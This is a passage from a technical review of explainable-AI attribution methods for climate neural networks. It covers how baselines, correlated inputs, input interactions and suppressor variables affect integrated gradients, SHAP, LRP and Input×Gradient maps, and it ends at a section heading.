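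But a zero input should get zero attribution if the baseline is also zero. The input is then the same as the baseline, as in the earlier example with a sine and a cosine, so there is nothing to attribute. Higgs and colleagues take this view of standardised data, where a variable close to its mean "rightly receives little attribution". Mamalakis and colleagues partly concede the point, suggesting that the maps may be more informative if we treat them as explanations relative to a blank image.

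In the shifted frames data, frame pixels are 0 and background pixels are −1, so an image of zeros is no longer blank. Measured against that image, the frames contribute nothing and the background accounts for the whole difference. The group's true map for the shifted data used the blank image, with −1 everywhere, as its baseline. The maps that changed therefore used a poor baseline that differed from the true map's.

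The label still describes a real danger, because someone who applied Input×Gradient to the shifted images without thinking about the baseline would conclude that the frames didn't matter. They could avoid this mistake by multiplying the slope by the input's distance from a chosen baseline, xᵢ − x̂ᵢ, instead of by the input itself. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) uses the climatological mean of each weather variable as the baseline.

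In the study's summary table, integrated gradients passes on zero inputs. That rating applies to the method in general, since a user can choose a baseline that avoids the problem. The test used an image of zeros as the baseline, so the method gave the frame interiors zero attribution. If the baseline had moved to −1 along with the data, every pixel would have kept its distance from the baseline, and the map would have been exactly the same as before the shift.

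Kindermans and colleagues had already found that shifting the input data left the integrated gradients map unchanged when the baseline was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, but altered the map when the baseline was fixed at zero. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that this comparison "lacks fairness" because only the black image shifted with the data. Shifting the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map. Deep SHAP probably passed the frames test because its baselines also came from the shifted data.

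The shift can differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also designed one that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit without changing the network's prediction. Input×Gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline all showed the cat. Climate scientists make a similar shift when they turn raw temperatures into anomalies, because they subtract a different average from each grid cell. An Input×Gradient map of the raw temperatures would contain the pattern of those averages, warm at the equator and cold at the poles.

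### One prediction, four baselines

In the baseline study, published in a journal in January 2023, Mamalakis and colleagues explained a single prediction against four baselines. Their network takes a map from one simulation and estimates the global temperature averaged over many simulations. The 80 simulations all come from one climate model and cover 1850 to 2100. They share the same outside influences, but each has its own natural variability, including El Niños. Averaging cancels most of that variability, so the network had to learn which parts of the map to ignore.

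The network was small, with 10,512 grid cells as input and two hidden layers of eight and five units. The group trained it on 70 of the simulations and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was about 0.07 °C. Given the 2022 map from the last simulation, it predicted 15.4 °C, almost exactly the true value. The group explained this prediction with integrated gradients and Deep SHAP.

| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | Sum of the attributions | Regions highlighted |
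|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean and North Pacific |

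The zero baseline sets the temperature to 0 °C everywhere, an input that did not appear in training. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude from the resulting attribution map that the network had learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0 °C. But the network may have learned something simpler. Any function that roughly averages the temperatures would give the tropics large positive attributions, because they are more than 20 °C warmer than the baseline.

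With 1850–1880 as the baseline, the map shows which regions the network used to recognize that the world had warmed. The high latitudes warmed strongly but contributed almost nothing. The researchers suspect that temperatures there vary too much naturally to be a reliable sign of global warming.

The 2025 baseline gives the clearest evidence about what the network ignores. That year's map has a strong El Niño or La Niña pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so temperatures there differ a lot from those of 2022, yet the region gets little attribution. Integrated gradients multiplies this difference by the average slope, so the slope must be small. The network apparently learned to treat the pattern as natural variability. A zero baseline could hide this, because a small slope times a difference of 27 degrees can still be a large attribution.

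An input can look important just because it is far from the baseline. Higgs and colleagues saw this in a small system with known equations when they changed the baseline from the system's mean state to an extreme one. Inputs close to the extreme state then got almost no attribution, and attributions grew with distance from it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated slope. A scientist can plot them separately to see which one makes a region stand out. Mamalakis and colleagues published maps of the first factor, which show how far 2022 was from each baseline.

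Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each of the four baselines. The group attributes this to the task being nearly linear, and the two methods do always agree on linear functions. A network with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results, but it learned the same task, so the methods could still differ on problems where inputs act jointly.

In this study, the baseline mattered far more than the method. If one team had used integrated gradients with a zero baseline and another had used Deep SHAP with the 1850–1880 mean, their maps would have looked very different, and they might have attributed the difference to the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues warned that any comparison of methods must use the same baseline. They also wrote that geoscientists who published attribution maps at the time typically didn't discuss the baseline.

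### Baselines hidden in the data

Before training a network, researchers usually standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero represents the mean. The division doesn't affect Input×Gradient, because it multiplies the gradient by the same number that it divides the input by. The subtraction makes the mean the baseline, even if the researchers didn't intend it.

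Zero is often a sensible baseline. In the temperature benchmark, for example, zero is the usual temperature for the season, and the true map uses the same baseline. Input×Gradient and LRP-z therefore had the right baseline automatically, so their good scores there don't show how they would do on data where zero is a less suitable baseline.

The result also depends on which mean the researchers subtract. Mamalakis and colleagues used one mean per variable, taken over all days and pixels, for their network that counts atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air). Suppose this mean is 25 millimetres of water vapour, and an atmospheric river raises the water vapour over a coast from its usual 10 millimetres to 25. The standardised input is then zero, so Input×Gradient gives the moisture there no attribution, even though it is far above normal. With a separate mean for each pixel, the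 same moisture would be well above the baseline and could get a large attribution.

LRP is more complicated because its baseline depends on the rule. Higgs and colleagues explain that LRP-z in effect compares each unit's inputs with zero, whereas LRP-α1β0 moves only the inputs with positive contributions towards zero and leaves the others unchanged. This happens separately for every unit, so LRP-α1β0 has no single baseline that a scientist could draw as a temperature map.

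The hidden baseline also matters when a program offers several methods. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for weather models that offers Input×Gradient for a quick overview and integrated gradients for more accurate attributions. Input×Gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero, so the two maps explain the same difference in the model's output only if integrated gradients also uses zero.

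*GeoXplain* (2026) describes a tool for the weather model Aurora that uses a smoothed copy of the input as the baseline for integrated gradients. This gives a quite different explanation than a climatological mean would. Smoothing removes sharp fronts and small storms, but a broad area of high pressure is nearly the same in the baseline as in the input, so it gets little attribution even if the forecast depends on it heavily. The same area could dominate the attribution map if the baseline were a climatological mean.

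### Choosing and reporting a baseline

The choice of baseline should start from the scientific question. To explain why a forecast is wetter than normal, the natural baseline is the average for that time of year. To explain why it is wetter than yesterday's forecast, the natural baseline is the atmospheric state that yesterday's forecast started from. Higgs and colleagues also suggest using another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) as the baseline, which would help a forecaster find out why two members disagree about a storm.

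Classifiers need fewer baselines because the classes already provide the alternative prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a score close to zero. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret this as an input that favours no class over another, and consider one such baseline enough. But no input can represent missing information because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, any value used to mark an input as absent is also a value the input could have.

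A climatological mean is easy to compute but may be a state that never occurs. For example, an average of many winters has no storms, and a network trained on real weather may behave oddly when given it as input. Higgs and colleagues therefore recommend realistic states, such as an observed day with similar large-scale conditions. Integrated gradients still has a problem with realistic baselines, because it also evaluates the network at points between the baseline and the input. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) notes that these intermediate inputs may have no physical meaning. If the baseline has a storm over Ireland and the input has one over Denmark, the halfway point has both storms at half strength.

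Another option is to use many real states as baselines and average the resulting attributions, as Deep SHAP can. The averaged attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for those states, and this average generally differs from the prediction for the average state. In the grid cell worked through earlier, the local function is 0.68 at an anomaly of +1 and −0.18 at −1, which average to 0.25. An anomaly of +2 gets an average attribution of 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38 with these two anomalies as baselines, but 0.63 with their mean, zero, as the only baseline.

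*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the baseline among five choices that define an attribution and proposes a checklist for reporting them. Readers need to know the baseline's values in physical units, including any mean subtracted during standardisation, and the network's prediction for the baseline. For the 2022 map, a caption could read: "Attributions in °C, relative to the 1850–1880 mean of the same simulation. The network predicts 15.4 °C for 2022 and 14.1 °C for the baseline, so the map sums to 1.3 °C."

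## Correlated inputs and networks that learn different functions

The best attribution methods scored about 0.8 on the temperature data, even though their baseline was right and the network accounted for 99% of the variance in the output. Part of the shortfall may arise because neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so a network can use either of two adjacent patches and predict almost equally well.

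### Two ways to miss the true map

*Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The value of grid cell x₂ is always twice that of x₁, and the true function uses only x₁, adding 0.25x₁ to the output. In one month, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 4. A network could learn any of these three functions from such data.

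| Learned function | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Both cells together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.125x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125x₁ + 0.0625x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All three make identical predictions for every sample, so accuracy scores can't distinguish them. If a network has learned the second one, a perfect attribution method will attribute the whole prediction to x₂, which has no effect in the true function. Researchers call the resulting map faithful because it reflects what the network computes, even though it doesn't match the true function.

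A map can also be wrong because the method misrepresents how the network works, as LRP-α1β0 did when it coloured the Atlantic red. Correlated inputs might make such errors more likely, because setting x₁ to zero while x₂ stays at 4 gives the network a pair of values that was absent from its training data.

If a map is unfaithful to the network, the scientist should try another method. But if the network has learned a different function, every faithful method will return the "wrong" map, and the scientist needs more data or has to ask a coarser question, such as how much the two cells contribute together. In the example, their combined contribution is 0.5 for all three functions.

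Statisticians call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues define it in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) as all the models of a given type whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best one's. Nobody can list every such neural network, so they train the same design many times and keep the networks close enough to the best. If the best classifies 96% of the test data correctly and ε is 0.01, they keep every network that classifies at least 95% correctly.

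### Strengthening the correlations

Krell and colleagues wanted to find out which of the two faults correlated inputs cause. They made nine versions of the temperature benchmark, each with stronger correlations than the last. To get each new correlation matrix, they mixed the previous one with a matrix of ones, in which every cell is perfectly correlated with every other:

new matrix = (1 − w) · previous matrix + w · matrix of ones

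The weight w rose in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 in the first version to 0.9 in the ninth. A mixture of two valid correlation matrices is also valid, so the team could still draw artificial oceans from it. Mixing in ones has the same effect as shrinking all the anomalies and then adding the same random number to every cell, which warms or cools the whole ocean together.

The steps compound, so by this formula two cells that were uncorrelated in the observations have a correlation of 0.1 in the first version, 0.28 in the second and 0.94 in the sixth. Negative correlations get weaker before they turn positive (−0.5 becomes −0.35 in the first version), so the team checked that the absolute values of the correlations grew overall.

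Each version got its own random piecewise linear function. The team generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million samples for each version, then trained ten networks on each of the 36 datasets. The ten networks differed only in their random initial weights. All 360 networks had the six hidden layers of the original benchmark.

For every network, the team used saliency, Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP to make attribution maps for 100 training and 100 validation samples. They included saliency only as a check, and as expected, the other two methods came much closer to the ground truth. They left out LIME because it had performed too poorly.

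They compared each map with the true map and with the other nine networks' maps for the same sample. The second comparison requires a stable attribution method, because instability in the method would look like disagreement between networks. KernelSHAP therefore needed its full 10,000 evaluations per map, or about 720 million to explain 200 samples for each of the 360 networks.

### The average held, but the spread grew

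The team expected the maps to agree less with the truth as the correlations grew, because there would be more functions a network could learn. With 1,000 training samples, average agreement didn't show this decline. It even rose at first, as did the networks' accuracy. Krell and colleagues suspect that the shared signal smooths out noise and makes the task easier to learn.

The scores for individual maps formed a fairly narrow bell curve in the first few versions but became more scattered as the correlations grew. The scatter increased sharply at the sixth version, where the formula makes even initially unrelated cells share most of their variation. A typical map was at least as good as before, but there were also more poor ones. A scientist who trains one network and looks at one map can't tell whether it is one of the poor ones.

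More data removed most of this spread. With a million samples, the scores for Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP were high and tightly grouped at every correlation strength. The team calls the match near-perfect but reports that it stayed imperfect even as R² approached 1. With enough samples, a network can evidently learn from the small differences between neighbouring cells.

*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect of sample size in five public datasets. SHAP explanations of equally good models varied a lot with fewer than 128 samples and converged as the number of samples grew.

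The 2024 poster by Krell and colleagues reports a smaller experiment with three networks and 40 samples, in which the maps were inconsistent at both extremes of input correlation. Without correlations, the networks had too little to learn from and predicted poorly. With very strong correlations, they predicted well, but many different functions could have produced equally good predictions, a problem that a scientist could not have detected from accuracy alone.

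The 2025 study also measured how concentrated the attributions were. As correlations grew, the attributions spread over more cells, which the team takes as a sign that the networks had learned more complex functions. A simpler explanation is that the true contributions should also become more even, because the anomalies in a single map are all of similar size when the whole ocean warms or cools together.

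### Did the methods misread the networks?

The growing spread could come from either fault, so Krell and colleagues also scored how faithful the maps were, using two tests that need no true map. For the first, they set 50 randomly chosen cells of the 460 to zero and recorded how much the prediction changed. A faithful map's attributions for those 50 cells should add up to about the same amount. They repeated this 30 times per map and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in prediction.

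For the second test, they set one cell at a time to each of five values: the mean, and half and one standard deviation above and below it. They then checked whether the cells with the largest absolute attributions also changed the prediction most.

As the correlations grew, both scores rose slightly and then stayed about level. KernelSHAP's scores were somewhat lower and more variable than Input×Gradient's but followed the same pattern. The team concludes that the spread grew because the networks had learned different functions, not because the methods had become less faithful.

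Comparing the two methods also supports this conclusion. Input×Gradient uses the slope at a single point, so two networks with nearly the same outputs could still get different maps if their slopes differ there. KernelSHAP does not calculate slopes, so if the disagreement between networks came only from noisy slopes, it should have been much smaller for KernelSHAP, but the results for the two methods were very similar.

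The faithfulness tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. A level score means only that the methods didn't get worse, and they could still be inaccurate. Both KernelSHAP and the first test also replace scattered cells with zeros, and the stronger the correlations, the less the resulting oceans resemble the training data. If a network behaves oddly on these inputs, KernelSHAP could describe that behaviour correctly and pass the test, but still explain poorly how the network handles realistic oceans.

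Krell and colleagues also cite work by Aas and colleagues in which KernelSHAP's results differed greatly from the Shapley values at correlations as low as 0.05. They differed partly because Aas and colleagues' definition requires missing inputs to take values that fit the inputs that are present, while KernelSHAP fills them in without regard to the others. The benchmark's true map compares each cell with zero regardless of its neighbours' values, so KernelSHAP's approach is the appropriate one for these data.

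### Adding neighbouring cells together

If the networks mostly differ in how they divide credit among neighbouring cells, their maps should agree better once those cells are combined, as in the last column of the table above. The team tested this with superpixels ranging from 1×1 to 8×8 cells. To save computation, they used only four of the ten networks.

Using 2×2 blocks instead of single cells substantially improved agreement with the truth, and the gain tended to be larger for more strongly correlated datasets. The maps of different networks also agreed better with one another. So most of the mismatch was between neighboring cells, and the networks were usually right about the wider region.

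An attribution for a block can come from running KernelSHAP on whole blocks, with all the cells in a block switched on or off together, or from running it on single cells and adding up the results. The two approaches gave almost identical scores. Krell and colleagues argue that switching correlated cells together would have given different values if correlations had misled KernelSHAP at the level of single cells. They take the match as further evidence that the networks differ and that KernelSHAP is accurate.

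Exact Shapley values would match in this way for any additively separable network, however strong the correlations, so the match can't show that correlated inputs are harmless to the method. The match would also hold if the network multiplied pairs of cells together, since each cell in a pair gets half of their joint effect and the halves add up to the same totals for the blocks. Only a joint effect of three or more cells can break it. If the output is abc, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, each cell gets 1/3. Cells a and b then add up to 2/3, but a block containing both and not c would get 1/2. The match therefore suggests that such effects were small in these networks and that KernelSHAP had run for long enough.

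Given this result, a scientist who already has a map of attributions for single cells can add them up into blocks without running anything again. This may not work for other networks. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* reports that explanations of a coastal-fog network depended heavily on how its inputs were grouped.

Blocks also have drawbacks. On this coarse grid, a 2×2 block spans more than 2,000 kilometres from north to south, so a warm current that raised the prediction and a cold one beside it that lowered it could cancel out, leaving the block with an attribution near zero. The largest blocks divide the globe into about a dozen pieces, which gives very few values for calculating a correlation.

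Square blocks also don't help when distant regions vary together. In their 2024 poster, Krell and colleagues propose grouping cells by how strongly they are correlated, wherever they are, so linked parts of the Pacific and Indian Oceans could belong to the same group. This requires choosing a correlation threshold, and any choice is partly arbitrary because correlations come in every strength.

### How an R² of 99% allows a score of 0.8

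As Mamalakis and colleagues recognised, the network only approximates the formula. Although it misses just 1% of the variance, this could still lower the score to 0.8, because errors in neighbouring cells can cancel in the network's output.

A simplified ocean shows how much they can cancel. Suppose it consists of separate patches of m cells. All cells have a variance of 1, any two cells in the same patch have a correlation of ρ, and different patches are independent. Each cell's true contribution is simply its anomaly, so every slope is 1. A network learns slopes that average 1 within each patch but scatter around that average with a standard deviation of s. Even a perfectly faithful map of this network would have a pattern correlation with the truth of about

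1/√(1 + s²)

while the share of the output's variance that the network misses is

s²(1 − ρ) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A scatter of s = 0.75 gives a pattern correlation of 0.8. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about one cell in eleven has the wrong sign. With patches of nine cells, the network still misses only 1% of the variance if the correlation within a patch is 0.86. The same 1% requires a correlation of about 0.97 with pairs of cells but only 0.69 with patches of 25, because errors cancel more in larger patches.

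Summing the values in each nine-cell patch would raise the score from 0.8 to more than 0.99, because the errors that cancel in the prediction also cancel in the patch's total. The superpixel test showed the same kind of improvement, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The benchmark's ocean isn't made of separate patches, and its local functions have bends, so these figures are only a guide. But they show that 0.8 and 99% can occur together even when the attribution method has no fault. If the original network learned a function that differs from the formula, that would also explain why integrated gradients, occlusion and Input×Gradient all scored about the same on it, since all three were describing that function. The superpixel result alone can't confirm this, because adding neighbouring cells together would also shrink random speckle from a poor method.

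### Disagreement between retrained networks as a warning

Researchers working with real data can't calculate how well an attribution map agrees with the truth, but they can train the same network several times and compare the maps. Krell and colleagues found that the more the maps from ten networks agreed with one another on a sample, the closer they came to the truth, and that the relationship was roughly linear. They suggest using disagreement between retrained networks as a warning that a map may provide little information about the real world.

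Low agreement between maps is a reliable warning that they are poor on average, even when the true map is unknown. If ten maps have an average correlation of r with one another, their average correlation with any other map, including the true one, can't be higher than √((1 + 9r)/10). For r = 0.3, the limit is 0.61.

High agreement between networks doesn't guarantee that their attributions are correct, because all the networks can make the same mistake. For example, suppose a linear model is trained on the two perfectly correlated cells from the table, with both weights starting at zero. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so the weight of x₂ is always twice the weight of x₁, and training ends at 0.05x₁ + 0.1x₂. Every repetition gives attributions of 0.1 and 0.4, although the true ones are 0.5 and 0.

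Repetitions with random starting weights would disagree. Adding 0.2 to the first weight and subtracting 0.1 from the second has no effect on any prediction, so training never corrects such a difference between networks. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the size of the starting weights. A team could reduce it by starting with smaller weights, but the results would be no closer to the truth.

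*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) provides independent support for the warning sign from outside climate science. The study tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data with known relationships, of the kind that business researchers analyse. Correlation between inputs was the main reason that explanations were wrong. High model accuracy was necessary for correct explanations but did not guarantee them. When equally accurate models agreed in their explanations, those explanations tended to be right, especially about which inputs mattered most. Agreement in the models' predictions was a much weaker sign that the explanations were right.

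Changing the starting weights, as the Krell team did, seems to be a good way to produce disagreement. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks in which they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They then checked how many top-ranked inputs two networks shared when both predicted the same class. Varying the starting weights generally gave the least overlap, although the differences were small on image data. They caution that different maps do not prove conclusively that two networks work differently inside.

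Training the same network design repeatedly still explores only part of the Rashomon set. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model whose predictions agree, and finds that their attributions still differ. Ten networks of one design could therefore produce similar attribution maps even if an equally accurate model of another type would produce a different one.

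A team that has trained ten networks can also average their maps. If each map scores 0.8 and their errors are unrelated, the average would score about 0.97. Averaging would not remove errors that the networks share. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing any averaged map with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation across networks for each input, and treating samples for which the networks' maps differ strongly as uncertain.

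### Where the findings may not hold

The true function in all these experiments is a sum with one term per cell, so the networks could err only in how much of the output they assigned to each cell. Real weather, however, depends on combinations of inputs. A network might also give weight to a cell, known as a suppressor variable, only because it helps cancel noise in another.

All 360 networks were fully connected. Krell and colleagues want to repeat the study with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring cells from the first layer on, so a single cell means less by itself. Saliency-based maps of convolutional networks were already noisy on the circles and squares, and the attribution methods may cause more of the disagreement with these networks.

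The team's method of strengthening the correlations may also have been a mild test. Mixing in ones adds the same signal everywhere and keeps the original pattern, which the team thinks is why good networks could still learn the right relationships. If two distant regions had been strongly correlated, a network could have relied on the wrong ocean, and grouping grid cells into 2×2 blocks would not have corrected the error. The team also used only one random function for each correlation strength in each dataset suite, so some of the differences between strengths may come from the functions.

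Real applications are probably harder, because their grids are usually much finer than 10°, which makes neighbouring cells more alike, and because they have far less data. The observational record of about 2,000 months is closest to the experiments with 1,000 samples, where the maps varied most from one network to the next.

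## What counts as the true contribution when inputs interact

The temperature benchmark has a clear true map because its function adds up one term per grid cell. Many atmospheric relationships aren't sums of this kind. The moisture that wind carries past a point, for example, is the humidity multiplied by the wind speed, so neither input contributes anything without the other. Benchmarks define the true contribution in such cases in several ways.

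### Splitting a product

The function F = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. It outputs 0 at the baseline, where both inputs are zero, so there are 6 units to attribute.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When the output is the product x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is the value of x₂. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, Input×Gradient therefore attributes 2 × 3 = 6 to x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 to x₂. Occlusion gives the same result because setting either input to zero removes the whole output. Each attribution is correct as the effect of setting one input to zero, but together they add up to 12, twice the output.

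Integrated gradients averages the slope for x₁ along the path from the baseline. The slope rises from 0 to 3, so it averages 1.5, and x₁ gets a contribution of 1.5 × 2 = 3. Shapley values average over the two orders in which we can switch on the inputs. Whichever input we switch on second takes the output from 0 to 6, so each input gets 3.

The function doesn't require an equal split, though one seems natural. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) restates a theorem that every method satisfying completeness and three other common axioms is a weighted average of path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some route and credits each input with the changes caused by moving it. If we move x₁ first and then x₂, the split is (0, 6). The opposite order gives (6, 0). A weighted average of the two can produce (1, 5),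 (4, 2) or any other split in between, and all of them satisfy the axioms.

To get a single answer, we need a further axiom. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists four axioms from which Shapley values follow: efficiency (another name for completeness), symmetry, additivity and a rule that an input with no effect gets nothing. Symmetry gives x₁ and x₂ equal shares of the product, because either input alone leaves the output at zero.

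Integrated gradients satisfies a different symmetry axiom from Shapley values and doesn't always agree with them. For F = x₁²·x₂ at the same point, where the output is 12, the Shapley values are (6, 6) because either input alone still produces an output of zero. Integrated gradients gives (8, 4). Whether the squared input should get twice the credit is a matter of convention, unless the governing equations give a physical reason.

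A benchmark with interactions has to adopt one of these conventions, and the choice affects which method scores best. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses Input×Gradient of the true function, rescaled to shares, as the truth. For the squared example, this gives two-thirds and one-third, so integrated gradients would get a perfect score and exact Shapley values would not. *CAS* (2026) uses exact Shapley values instead. Its benchmark has three on-off treatments with adjustable interactions, so computing the true values takes only eight evaluations of the known function per case.

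Another approach is to report the interaction separately. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests whether methods can separate an input's standalone effect from its interactions, using functions such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄. It runs each test on the true function, where any error must come from the method rather than from imperfect training, and again on models fitted to noisy data.

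The size of an interaction depends on the baseline. Take the product x₁x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. From a baseline of (1, 1), the product rises from 1 to 6. Changing only x₁ adds 1, changing only x₂ adds 2, and the remaining 2 units are the joint effect. From a baseline of (0, 0), all 6 units are joint.

### Dividing credit between correlated inputs

Correlated inputs can have more than one "true" Shapley value even when they don't interact. Suppose a network computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.9, and this month both equal 1. To calculate Shapley values, we need to know what the network would predict if an input were missing.

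Interventional Shapley values draw the missing input from its marginal distribution, regardless of the known input. Conditional Shapley values, which some researchers call observational, draw it from its distribution given the known input. For example, if we know only that x₂ is 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9.

| Known inputs | Prediction, interventional | Prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
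| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional value of x₂ is 0.45, the average of the 0.9 it adds if we learn it first and the 0 it adds if we learn it second. x₁ gets the other 0.55. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two definitions of a missing input agree only when the inputs are independent.

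Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional values as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the better definition. They distinguish a property of the real world from the number we feed into the network. We can change the number without changing the world, and if the network ignores the number, its attribution should be zero. The usual objection, also raised against deletion tests, is that changing inputs this way produces unrealistic ones.

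Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, starting with those that the Shapley values ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model like theirs an input's interventional value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is replaced with its average. But the result does show that these values are useful for telling an applicant what would change the bank's decision.

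Their other experiment is closer to climate research. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. Similarly, a network trained on a short climate record may use only one of two neighbouring ocean cells, and conditional values would highlight both. They would also highlight a cell with no effect of its own if its neighbours had one, so the highlighted cells are only candidate causes.

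The true map in the temperature benchmark follows the interventional convention. Koenen and Wright (2024) also use additive simulations with known terms in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They object to benchmarks that use slopes as the truth for methods meant to divide up the output, and contrast their approach with benchmarks that use Shapley values.

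### XAI-Bench and exact Shapley values

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced XAI-Bench, one of the benchmarks that use Shapley values, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. As in the temperature benchmark, they draw inputs from a known distribution, generate outputs from a chosen function and train a model. Because they know the distribution, they can work out which values the missing inputs are likely to take given the others, and so calculate the trained model's conditional Shapley values exactly. These values provide a reference for any model, with or without interactions, and describe what the model learned instead of what it should have learned.

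In one test, Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on inputs that all had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Attributions from SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, had a correlation of 0.93 with the exact values, compared with 0.81 for standard SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. Standard SHAP scored lower partly because it estimates interventional values, while the team scored it against conditional ones.

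The ranking also depended on the score. A method called breakDown came last when compared with the exact Shapley values, scoring −0.13, but first on monotonicity, which measures whether the inputs' effects follow the expected order as the researcher adds them one by one. But monotonicity hardly separated the methods, since they all scored between 0.52 and 0.56, as did random numbers.

The team also made artificial versions of real datasets, much as the Colorado State group did with sea-surface temperatures. On a synthetic dataset based on 11 chemical properties of wine, SHAPR scored 0.95 and SHAP scored 0.83. Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for 11 inputs, but not for a map with hundreds of cells.

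XAI-Bench uses mostly additive functions, so it tests correlation more thoroughly than interaction. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) includes synthetic data in which researchers can adjust the two independently.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

A network can sometimes predict a quantity better by using an input that is unrelated to it. Suppose a satellite's temperature reading is x₁ = signal + noise, where the noise comes from haze, and a second instrument measures only the haze, x₂ = noise. We want the signal, so the best prediction is y = x₁ − x₂. This formula requires the haze reading, even though x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

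If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the prediction is 3 − 2 = 1. With a zero baseline, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and interventional Shapley values all give (3, −2). These values describe the formula accurately, but a scientist could easily misread the −2 as evidence that haze goes with low temperatures.

Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem, because they still give the haze a negative attribution. If the signal and the noise are independent and equally variable, our best guess from x₁ = 3 alone is that half of it, 1.5, is signal. Learning x₂ then lowers the guess to 1. The resulting attributions are 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂, the haze.

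Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many methods on a similar two-class problem. Saliency, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP gave credit to the suppressor. In one of their settings, the best possible classifier weights the suppressor about as heavily as the informative input. Deletion tests don't reveal this problem, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

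Some methods did give the suppressor zero. One is the pattern method, which measures how each input covaries with the model's output over the whole dataset. In the haze example, the output equals the signal, which is independent of the haze, so x₂ gets zero.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that an input should receive a nonzero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. This standard, which they call the statistical association property, would rule out credit for suppressors. They argue that people who use attribution maps to check models or make discoveries already assume it. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust for that rise, and a doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that older people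 are at greater risk.

The disagreement with Janzing and colleagues arises from imagining different changes. If the haze gets thicker, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the prediction stays the same. But if only the recorded value of x₂ changes, perhaps because the instrument fails, the prediction changes.

### XAI-TRIS

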